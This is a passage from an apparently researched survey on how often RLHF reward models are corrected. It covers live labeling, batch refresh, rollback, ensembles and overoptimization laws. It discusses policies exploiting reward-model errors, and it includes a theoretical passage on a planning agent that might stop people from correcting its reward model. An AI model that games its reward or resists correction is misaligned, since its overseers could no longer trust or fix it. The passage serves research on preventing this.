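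Their motive was close to the original argument for live correction. They had found that reward models became less reliable at high scores and blamed a shortage of labeled examples there. A policy trained to score highly would produce more high-scoring outputs to label. Because reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, they showed labelers outputs from several policies at once, taken from different iterations and points in training.

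Labelers preferred the refreshed models to models trained on the earlier data, but Bai and colleagues warned that this comparison was uneven because the refreshed model had about 20% more data and better training settings. They therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs and another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among outputs from the starting model, the best-scoring of several samples from that model, and the weekly policies. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model.

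This is good evidence that labels on better and more recent outputs are more useful than additional labels on old ones. However, the pool of labelers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved, so some of the gain may have come from better judgment in the later labels. The experiment also did not test labels that arrived during the run. Ziegler and colleagues did test this, but they compared it with a reward model that was never trained on the policy's outputs. Both results favor fresh labels, but neither shows whether a weekly refresh performs worse than live labeling.

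The weekly labels also lacked comparisons about harmful behavior, a gap that matters for safety. Bai and colleagues had collected some 44,000 comparisons from attempts to provoke harmful answers, nearly all of them on the starting model. The 22,000 weekly comparisons covered only helpfulness, so they did not correct how the reward model scored harmful answers from the weekly policies. A scheduled refresh can therefore leave part of a reward model uncorrected.

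Meta collected far more labels, in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totaled more than 1.4 million. It used them to train successive reward models and five versions of the chat policy. According to the *Llama 2* report, Meta considered it important to collect labels on the latest policy before each new round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's outputs change.

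Meta also scored the policy with a separate reward model, trained on public data, to check whether the policy was exploiting the reward models it was trained against. The scores had not diverged, and Meta's researchers hypothesized that the repeated updates might be helping. This is plausible, but the separate reward model could have shared some of the same errors.

Each new label also became less informative as the policies improved, because annotators rated more and more pairs as nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time when annotators called it significantly better, but only 54.7% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Bai and colleagues saw the same tendency, with accuracy falling from 74% on the starting model's outputs to 67% on the weekly policies' outputs. Live labeling would have this problem too, since it also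 asks people to compare outputs from an improving policy.

| Work | Reward model during a run | Reward model between runs | Whose outputs labelers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, online condition | Refitted 19 times | Not part of the design | The starting model's, then the current policy's |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Fixed | Retrained on all labels so far, for four generations | Supervised models', people's and, increasingly, trained policies' |
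| Ouyang and colleagues | Fixed | Open to retraining on new comparisons | Mostly supervised policies', some from trained policies |
| Bai and colleagues | Fixed | Retrained roughly weekly for about five weeks | The starting model's, then the latest policies' (helpfulness only) |
| *Llama 2* | Fixed | Retrained as weekly batches arrived | Successive versions of the chat policy |

All four batched pipelines froze the reward model only within a run, but they varied widely in how much they refreshed it between runs. The projects date from 2020 to 2023, so they show how practice moved away from live labeling, not how often developers refresh reward models in 2026.

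### Testing a reward model before using it

Developers can also test a fixed reward model, reject it if it fails, and know that the policy will train on the version they tested. After a live refit, earlier test results apply only to the old version. This advantage is partly an inference from how these teams worked. Ziegler and colleagues said that batching lets developers work on the reward model by itself, which makes this testing possible, but they were thinking of faults in the machine learning.

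Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. Their larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people, which showed a bias toward longer summaries. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had merely learned the tastes of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy dropped only from 72.4% on the training labelers to 69.6% on the held-out group.

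Some safeguards also depend on the exact scale of the scores. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score on prompts marked as risky and whenever the safety score fell below 0.15. Meta chose this threshold using test data, where 89% of the responses below it were unsafe and it caught 55% of unsafe responses. If the safety model changed in the middle of a run, the same threshold might catch more or fewer responses, and Meta would have to measure these rates again.

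Such tests are limited because a reward model can predict held-out preferences well and still fail once a policy optimizes against it, as the work on causal confusion showed. A fixed reward model also allows a more demanding check. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and scored the policy with the other. A widening gap between the two models' scores revealed overoptimization without new human labels, although Bai and colleagues cautioned that both models might share a weakness.

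Fixed reward models also let researchers run many experiments with one set of labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties against a single reward model, and Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes. With live labeling, each run needs labels for its own outputs. Ten runs with 50,000 live labels each would take 500,000 labels, whereas ten runs against one reward model can share the same 50,000. Stiennon and colleagues also published their comparisons, so anyone can train a reward model on the same data. Ziegler and colleagues released training code, but only for the offline case.

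### Starting again after each refresh

Batch refresh lets developers discard a policy that has learned an exploit, whereas under live labeling the policy must unlearn it. Stiennon and colleagues started their final policy from the supervised model rather than from the policies they had trained against the third reward model. Bai and colleagues likewise trained a new policy in every iteration. An exploit that an earlier policy had learned then remains only as labeled examples in the reward model's data, where it can help improve the reward model.

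Meta's procedure shows how an exploit might get around this. Meta started each new version of the chat policy from the base model, but through the fourth version it trained the policy only by rejection sampling. The most recent policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and Meta trained the new version to imitate the highest-scoring one. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at some things, such as rhyming. Meta then added the top answers from all earlier versions, which helped. But if an old answer had been selected because of a reward model's mistake, training on it could carry the mistake into the new version, unless a corrected reward model scored the answer again.

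Rejection sampling also limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's errors before the next refresh. The policy writes all its answers before the update, so the reward model can only select from answers the policy already produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy changes after every step, and each step can build on an exploit from the previous one. According to figures from Stiennon and colleagues, choosing the best of 64 summaries corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.2, compared with 18 for their final policy of the same size. Meta's repeated rounds could add up to a larger change, but new labels could arrive between them.

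### How long the reward model stays frozen

For its last version, Meta added PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after rejection sampling. A PPO run took 200 to 400 iterations, averaging about 330 seconds each on the largest model, so the reward model stayed frozen for about 18 to 37 hours of training. That is short compared with a weekly labeling cycle, which makes freezing the reward model seem less risky. During that time, however, the policy generated and trained on 100,000 to 200,000 answers.

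Live labeling would have been possible. In the 2018 Atari experiments, human labels arrived about every six hours, and at that pace a run of this length would have had time for three to six corrections. Meta also had plenty of labels, with its last weekly batch averaging more than 35,000 comparisons a day. But a day-long run does not leave time to find careless labelers, investigate disagreements and test the new reward model before the policy starts learning from it. Developers who freeze the reward model for that day accept that the policy may exploit its existing errors, but they avoid passing on new errors from unchecked labels.

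## The case that human correction is too slow and too sparse

Advocates of live labeling and batch refresh both assume that a mistake in the reward model can wait a few hours or a week for correction. This is reasonable when the mistake makes a summary worse, but less reasonable when the policy can do serious harm the first time it acts on the mistake, or when the mistake is so rare that no labeler sees it. A third group therefore argues that continued labeling is useful, but that no safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use) should depend on it.

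### Feedback comes after the behavior

Leike and colleagues, who proposed online feedback, conceded part of this case. They pointed out that a label on the policy's own behavior concerns an outcome that has already happened. This does no harm in a video game, which can restart. Outside a simulation, some outcomes are too harmful to happen even once, such as a personal assistant sending an email it should never write or a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. To prevent the poisonous meal, the reward model has to give it a low score before any labeler has seen one. In their terms, the reward model has to be accurate off-policy, meaning on behavior that the policy has never tried.

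People can sometimes supply that accuracy in advance. Leike and colleagues suggested that users could warn about likely pitfalls, or that a generative model could create hypothetical scenes for them to judge. They worried that videos of such unfamiliar situations might omit important details or confuse people, and thought descriptions in ordinary language might work better. They also suggested training a separate model to block dangerous actions, since a policy may still take a heavily penalized action when the expected later reward is larger. Blocking requires more of people, who must know which actions lead to the bad outcome. These methods would provide information that live labeling doesn't, but only about failures that a person has anticipated or a model has generated.

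### Policies that plan

Delays in labeling matter more if the policy can plan. Leike and colleagues discussed model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and simulates the results of possible actions before choosing one. They expected this to improve safety because the reward model could score the poisonous meal in simulation, and the agent would choose another recipe. The agent could also ask people about outcomes that had not yet occurred. All this depended on the reward model being accurate off-policy.

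An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward will tend to find the reward model's errors. Suppose that no plan is worth more than 5 points, and that the reward model scores every plan correctly except for one in 10,000, which it scores at 9. A policy that learns by trial and error has to try such a plan by chance before the reward leads it to repeat the plan more often, and labelers may notice during that time. A planner that scores 100,000 candidates will almost certainly find a faulty one and choose it immediately. Nobody will have labeled anything like it, because the agent has never done it before. Labelers will see it only after the agent has acted, which is soon enough to correct a bad summary but too late if the agent has served someone a poisonous meal.

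A more capable planner could also take the labelers into account. Leike and colleagues noted that an agent has no incentive to rewrite its reward function if it judges future outcomes with its current reward model. By the same reasoning, the agent could gain by preventing people from correcting that model, because a corrected version would steer it away from outcomes the current one scores highly. This argument is theoretical. It assumes an agent that pursues the reward model's score as a goal, understands its own training and can interfere with it, and nothing in the Atari or summarization experiments suggests that those policies met these conditions. But if an agent did meet them, more frequent labels would not solve the problem, even if the labelers never made a mistake.

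Developers could partly protect against reward model errors by penalizing plans that lead to unfamiliar situations, or by training several reward models and letting the agent act only on plans that all of them score well. But both methods would also rule out good plans that are new, and an error common to all the reward models would still get through.

### Whether labels can keep up

Labels may also arrive too slowly for policies that don't plan. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave (2023), of the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, argued that many alignment methods are vulnerable because they use one AI system to train or check another, which can exploit the first. He rated the risk as high for RLHF, where the training objective rewards the policy for exploiting the reward model. He considered online training a major advantage, but saw a significant risk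 that the policy would find exploits faster than people could correct them, or would learn to fool those people.

Much of Gleave's evidence came from other kinds of machine learning. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponents won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well. According to Gleave, training an opponent took less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The core weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Gleave also noted that in RLHF itself, reward models for language still gave high scores to gibberish even when developers had updated them online or in rounds, so training also needed a KL penalty.

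The main Go result is weak evidence about live correction because the opponents attacked a fixed program, much as a policy exploits a frozen reward model. The retrained versions of KataGo are better evidence because they resemble a reward model after a refit. Their results show that training on known exploits does not necessarily remove the underlying weakness.

A defender of online labeling can accept all of this and still disagree with the conclusion, because the reward model only has to be right, on average, about what the current policy does and about the small changes the next stretch of training may bring. Each round of labels makes a little more optimization safe, and the KL penalty helps keep the policy from moving too far before the next round. The reward model doesn't have to withstand every possible attack, since developers deploy only the policy, and errors about behavior the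 policy never approaches do no harm. On this view, a fragile reward model makes RLHF more expensive, because people have to label more often, but not more dangerous. Developers also have a commercial reason to pay for the labels, since exploitation makes their products worse.

The number of labels needed depends on how well each correction generalizes. Suppose that a policy can raise its score with any combination of 20 stylistic tricks. If one label trains the reward model to stop rewarding a trick wherever it appears, 20 labels may be enough. If each label fixes only the exact combination that the labeler saw, covering every combination would take more than a million labels. Developers might then do just as well by training the policy directly on human judgments, without a reward model. Real reward models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the experience with KataGo is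 a reason not to assume that they are close to the first.

The amount of human labeling needed also depends on how much the policy has to learn. If the starting model can already write a polite and accurate answer, reinforcement learning only has to make it do so reliably, and a few rounds of labels may be enough. Teaching an ability that the starting model lacks probably takes many more training steps, and the policy could exploit an error in the reward model long before people had labeled enough of its behavior. For general writing, training may seldom need to teach new abilities, because a model that predicts the writing of many people may already have abilities that no single person has. This is less plausible for tasks on which developers want the policy to do better than anyone whose work it has learned from. The commercial success of RLHF doesn't settle whether human correction is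 fast enough, because developers may be using RLHF on the tasks that suit it.

The online Atari runs by Ibarz and colleagues, in which exploitation was temporary, give the defenders some support. But each policy learned only one game, and the simulated labeler answered promptly. If labels came too slowly to keep up with an ordinary assistant, the policy would most likely move from one exploit to the next, making it useless but probably not very dangerous. The defenders' argument is therefore convincing for average quality, provided that labels arrive often enough. It is much weaker for a rare failure that does serious harm, because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about that case.

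Gleave did not expect reward models to become robust before transformative AI arrived. He gave researchers a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness by then, a 45% chance of solving it later, and a 35% chance of never solving it. These are subjective estimates, and he set a low bar by counting the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. He was more optimistic about fault-tolerant methods, which are designed to work even when some of the AI systems involved are exploitable. For instance, developers could run several independent checks and keep the results out of training, so that training never rewards the policy for passing them.

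### The chance of seeing an exploit

Simple arithmetic shows how easily labelers can miss a rare exploit. If a fraction p of the policy's outputs contain the exploit and labelers examine n outputs chosen at random, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of outputs with the exploit | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
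| 1% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 10% | About 30,000 |

Meanwhile, the policy receives the undeserved reward every time it uses the exploit. In a run of 100,000 to 200,000 answers, like Meta's, an exploit that appears in 0.1% of answers would be rewarded 100 to 200 times, while a sample of 1,000 answers would contain one case on average. One case may not be enough to correct the reward model, and the chance that the sample contains five or more is under half a percent. The planner in the earlier example is much more likely to find an error than the labelers are, because it scores 100,000 plans while they examine 1,000 outputs.

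These figures assume p stays the same. In practice, reinforcement learning makes a rewarded exploit more common, and so easier to find. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.01% of outputs and doubles between rounds of labeling, and labelers examine 1,000 outputs in each round. By the end of the fifth round, they have about a 95% chance of having seen it, though it is still in only 0.16% of outputs. For exploits that can spread to all of the policy's outputs, this growth strongly favors continued labeling.

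A random sample of outputs is much less likely to catch an exploit that depends on a rare kind of request. Suppose one customer in 1,000 asks a phone company's assistant about a discontinued tariff, and the assistant learns to promise these customers refunds that don't exist. Even if it does so every time, the false promises will make up only 0.1% of its outputs, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs will miss all of them 37% of the time.

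Labelers can improve their odds of finding a rare exploit by choosing which outputs to examine. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.01% of outputs, and a filter flags 1% of all outputs as suspicious, including 80% of those with the exploit. The exploit then appears in 0.8% of flagged outputs, and labeling 1,000 of these instead of 1,000 random outputs raises the chance of seeing it from about 10% to over 99.9%.

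Developers could build such a filter in several ways. They could flag outputs on which several reward models disagree, much as the 2017 algorithm did, or outputs with unusually high scores. Leike and colleagues suggested using the reward model's own uncertainty, but they thought that deep learning in 2018 could not estimate uncertainty well enough on unfamiliar inputs. They also suggested training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model and having people review what the agents found. They warned that developers might not be able to afford the extra labeling.

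A filter can also hide an exploit that random sampling might have caught. If the filter never flags the exploit, labelers who examine only flagged outputs will never see it. Developers would therefore still need to choose some of the outputs for labeling at random.

### Returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint

Developers could also let a policy find the exploits and then throw that policy away. They would save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy's weights, and then follow four steps:

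1. Train the policy for a while on the current reward model.
2. Have people label the resulting policy's behavior.
3. Refit the reward model on the new labels.
4. Return the policy to the checkpoint and train it again on the corrected reward model.

They could do this once per checkpoint, or repeat it until labelers approved of the result, then save a new checkpoint and continue from there.

With the repeated version, the policy that developers keep was never trained on a reward that labelers later rejected. The objection that feedback is only reactive is also weaker here, because the labels cover behavior that this policy might have learned but hasn't. There is also time to check the labels, as with batch refresh.

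Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues also trained new policies after updating their reward models, but they did not roll back to an approved checkpoint partway through training, which would have preserved the progress made up to that point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests a related procedure and reports that restarting from the base policy in every round is robust but limits the flexibility of optimization. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues periodically reset the policy during training and obtained higher reward with less drift from the starting model, but resetting a policy does not by itself correct the reward model.

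Rollback is expensive. If a run has ten segments and each takes three attempts, developers pay for 30 segments of training and 30 rounds of labeling. A PPO run of 37 hours, at the upper end of Meta's range, would take about 110 hours, plus the time spent waiting for labels. The number of attempts would at least give some indication of the reward model's reliability, since a more reliable model should need fewer. Whether the extra safety justifies the cost depends on whether exploitation leaves lasting effects that ordinary correction can't remove. If it doesn't, developers could get much the same result from online training for less money.

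Approval would not rule out rare exploits either. If labelers find none in 1,000 random outputs, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of outputs contain one. Repeating the process until labelers approve also makes it more likely that any remaining exploit is one they don't recognize. And returning to old weights doesn't undo what the policy did in the meantime, such as sending an email, so developers would have to run these attempts where the policy can't do lasting harm.

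## How far optimization can go before a reward model fails

Developers who freeze a reward model can argue that its errors do little harm if training stops early enough, and that they can correct those errors by refreshing the model before the next run. If they are right, labeling during the run is an unnecessary expense. Their argument depends on how far a policy can move from its starting point before its true quality falls, and on whether anyone would notice the decline.

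### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements in 2022, on models that are small compared with later ones. Their gold reward came from the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

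They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, but the selection moves its output away from the starting distribution by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Most of the PPO experiments used no KL penalty.

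Under both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it with n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

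The peak under reinforcement learning follows from setting the derivative to zero:

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1)

At the peak, the gain is b times d. The gain falls back to zero when log d = a/b, at a distance that is always e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. For illustration, suppose a is 3 and b is 1. The gold reward then peaks near d = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55, and the gain is gone near d = 20, a KL divergence of about 400. At twice the peak distance, the policy still keeps 61% of its best gain, so stopping slightly late loses little of it.

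Estimating where the peak lies is harder. If b were a quarter smaller, a/b would be 4 and the peak would move out to d = 20, where the gain from the first reward model had fallen back to zero. A KL limit that suits one reward model can therefore be badly wrong for another. It can also be wrong for another optimization method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

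Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That is mildly reassuring about larger policies, but Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. They also warned that the curves might not hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

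They also offered an interpretation of the two constants. Part of a reward model's error behaves like random noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected true gain is the gain in score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so this kind of noise makes the score too optimistic but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to distribution shift, which they associated with b. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data but stop being better beyond it.

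These curves describe a reward model that is never corrected. The peak marks how far developers can optimize a policy against it before further optimization makes the policy worse.

### What more labels on old behavior can buy

If a frozen reward model fails too early, developers could simply train it on more comparisons before the run. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much this helps. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

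√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use.

Training can be modeled as picking the best response from a large pool of responses whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of N random draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above average. A KL divergence of K allows a selection about as strong as the best of e^K draws, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). The labels set a separate limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. Even if every labeled response is relevant to the request, the policy's gain can't exceed roughly σ√(2 log 2M). This ceiling is about 4.5 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and about 4.9 with 100,000. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the ceiling by 11% and justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

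Aouad and colleagues checked the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M accounted for only 57%. The pattern also held for proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels.

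This is evidence against trying to make a frozen reward model safe by labeling more of the starting model's outputs, but it is weaker evidence for live labeling. The theory assumes that someone chooses the pairs before learning anything about their quality, and Aouad and colleagues left adaptive collection to future work. Labeling the current policy's outputs is adaptive because the policy has moved toward responses that earlier labels favored. The experiments also selected among sampled responses instead of training a policy.

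### Stopping in time

Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of several sizes and found that the penalty helped only by keeping the policy from moving as far. At any given distance from the starting policy, penalized and unpenalized policies earned the same gold reward, although the penalized ones had higher proxy scores. The researchers cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

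If a penalty amounts to early stopping, developers still have to decide where to stop. They can't rely on the proxy's score, because it keeps rising after the true reward peaks. They can ask people to judge several checkpoints and keep the best, which is sensible and probably common. Those judgments are human labels on the policy's newest behavior, so developers could also use them to correct the reward model.

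*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stopping signal that needs no new human labels. Its reward model compresses each response into a representation meant to keep only what predicts human preference. Responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses in that representation. The method flags responses so far out that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would be expected there, and developers can stop training when the flagged share rises. GPT-4 decided which responses counted as exploitation, so the signal's value depends partly on GPT-4's judgment. The method would also miss exploits that resemble the starting model's ordinary responses.

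Direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also need to be stopped before further optimization makes the policy worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

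### When a small KL divergence is no protection

The KL penalty doesn't account for which scores are mistaken, so it can fail completely, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).

They wrote the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Their result depends on how often very large errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls at least exponentially as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly than any exponential, so extremely large values are still rare but more likely than in a light-tailed one.

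Suppose the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed because of errors, and one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses five times in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 5 or more, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.07. If one response in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, giving those responses five times in a million raises the average score at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. By moving to ever rarer and more overrated responses, a policy can raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true value stays about where it started. This would not work if the scores followed a standard normal distribution, because making scores above 1,000 appear five times in 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 2,500.

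The policy in this example behaves normally at least 995 times in 1,000. A limit on the policy's average movement is weakest against rare failures like these, which are also the ones random labeling is most likely to miss.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random strings of text and, for one of them, answers from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that scored unusually well. A policy that used their best find 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to justify that much divergence.

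These tests don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline. Kwa and colleagues suspected that independence was the assumption that failed. In their example of how it can fail, a reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large, unbiased errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Heavy optimization selects those responses, and average quality returns to its starting level, even though the errors are neither heavy-tailed nor biased.

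The theorem establishes that policies with this kind of catastrophic failure exist, but Kwa and colleagues noted that training may not find them. Capping the score would rule out the extreme version, but it can also hide real differences between outcomes. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses. Kwa and colleagues' results still undercut the claim that a KL penalty alone makes a frozen reward model safe.

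### Asking several reward models

An ensemble attacks the errors more directly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights for the scoring layer and the data in a different order. They then combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimization uses the average. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus a multiple of the variance:

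R = mean − λ · variance

If four models give a response 5 points and the fifth gives it 0, the mean is 4 and the variance is also 4. With λ at 0.5, the response scores 2 under uncertainty weighting and 0 under worst-case optimization. A response that earned 4 from all five models would beat it under either rule, but the two would tie under a plain average.

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design, both as it was and with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the resulting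 policy was considerably worse.

This is the best result for frozen reward models so far, because it protects against reward model errors without simply holding the policy back. But it only protects against errors on which the five models differ. A shortcut that fits the shared labels can mislead all five, as it can the three reward models of the 2017 algorithm, and then even the lowest score is inflated.

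The experiments by Coste and colleagues can't show how common such shared errors are in practice, because the added noise was random. Each ensemble member also has to score every response, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computation as a reason to look for uncertainty estimates that need less of both.

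### What a refresh adds

New labels can correct errors that an ensemble shares. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the effect of refreshing. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stretches, each with a newly trained reward model, then each stretch adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The refreshes contribute the last term, b·d·log k. With a = 3 and b = 1 as before, the formula gives these gains:

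| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain with one frozen reward model | Gain with four in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 | 17.6 |
| 14.8 | 218 | 4.5 | 25.0 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 30 | 900 | −12.0 | 29.6 |

Refreshing the reward model matters most where a frozen one would already have failed. The term grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100. At the same distance, the 20 fits in Ziegler and colleagues' online runs would add a little under twice as much as five weekly refreshes. By this estimate, more frequent correction is always better, but the first few refreshes bring most of the benefit.

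The estimate is least trustworthy for continuous correction, because it absurdly predicts that the gain grows without limit as k does. The cause is the curve's infinite slope near the starting point. Gao and colleagues already thought the curve was wrong in that region, and very frequent updates would keep every stretch of optimization inside it. They also assumed that a and b stay the same after each refresh and that distances add up. The refreshes don't change the a term, so they don't reduce the random noise it reflects.

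### Four rounds of refreshing

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi directly tested refreshing the reward model. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the simulated labeler. In each of four rounds, the labeler compared the latest policy's responses on 1,000 instructions, the researchers trained a new reward model, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so it did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. They repeated nearly every setup eight times.

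In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence when the policy was restarted from the supervised model each round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth under every setup. Some of the mismatch was visible only in the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, not in their averages, and it grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

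Training the reward model on all labels from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This is partly because it had more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first. The study has no run with 4,000 labels on the starting model's outputs, which would separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of having newer ones. But a setup that kept only the latest 1,000 labels also clearly beat the first round, so labels on recent behavior gave a more robust reward model even when the number of labels was equal.

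Even so, the first round may have been unusually easy to improve on. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Their models and data were different, so the threshold may not apply here, but a refresh probably helps less when the reward model starts with 50,000 comparisons.

Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from successive rounds did not clearly beat using the latest model alone. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling all the labels.

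Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. That policy improved steadily but did not catch up with the one restarted from the supervised model, and the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

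Online reward model training always continues from the last policy, so this result is some evidence against it. The comparison is inexact because Wolf and colleagues gave the policy 6,000 steps between corrections, long enough to do serious damage, while live labeling is meant to correct the reward model before damage builds up. Their experiment supports restarting the policy after refreshing the reward model, rather than continuing from the last policy, but it didn't test corrections during a round.

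### Updating after every 64 labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared all three regimes in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using Google DeepMind's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In place of human labelers, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. This reward model compared two responses to each of up to 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64.

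- Offline training collected all the labels on the starting model's responses, fitted one reward model and then trained the policy.
- Periodic training stopped every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. It then retrained the reward model on all labels so far, trained a new policy from the starting model, and used that policy to write the next responses.
- Online training adjusted both the reward model and the policy after every batch, which comes to more than 3,000 updates over 200,000 labels.

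A fourth method trained online and also selected which pairs of responses the labeler would compare. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted the labeler's choice for every pair. The method then sent the labeler the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most, much as the 2017 algorithm had.

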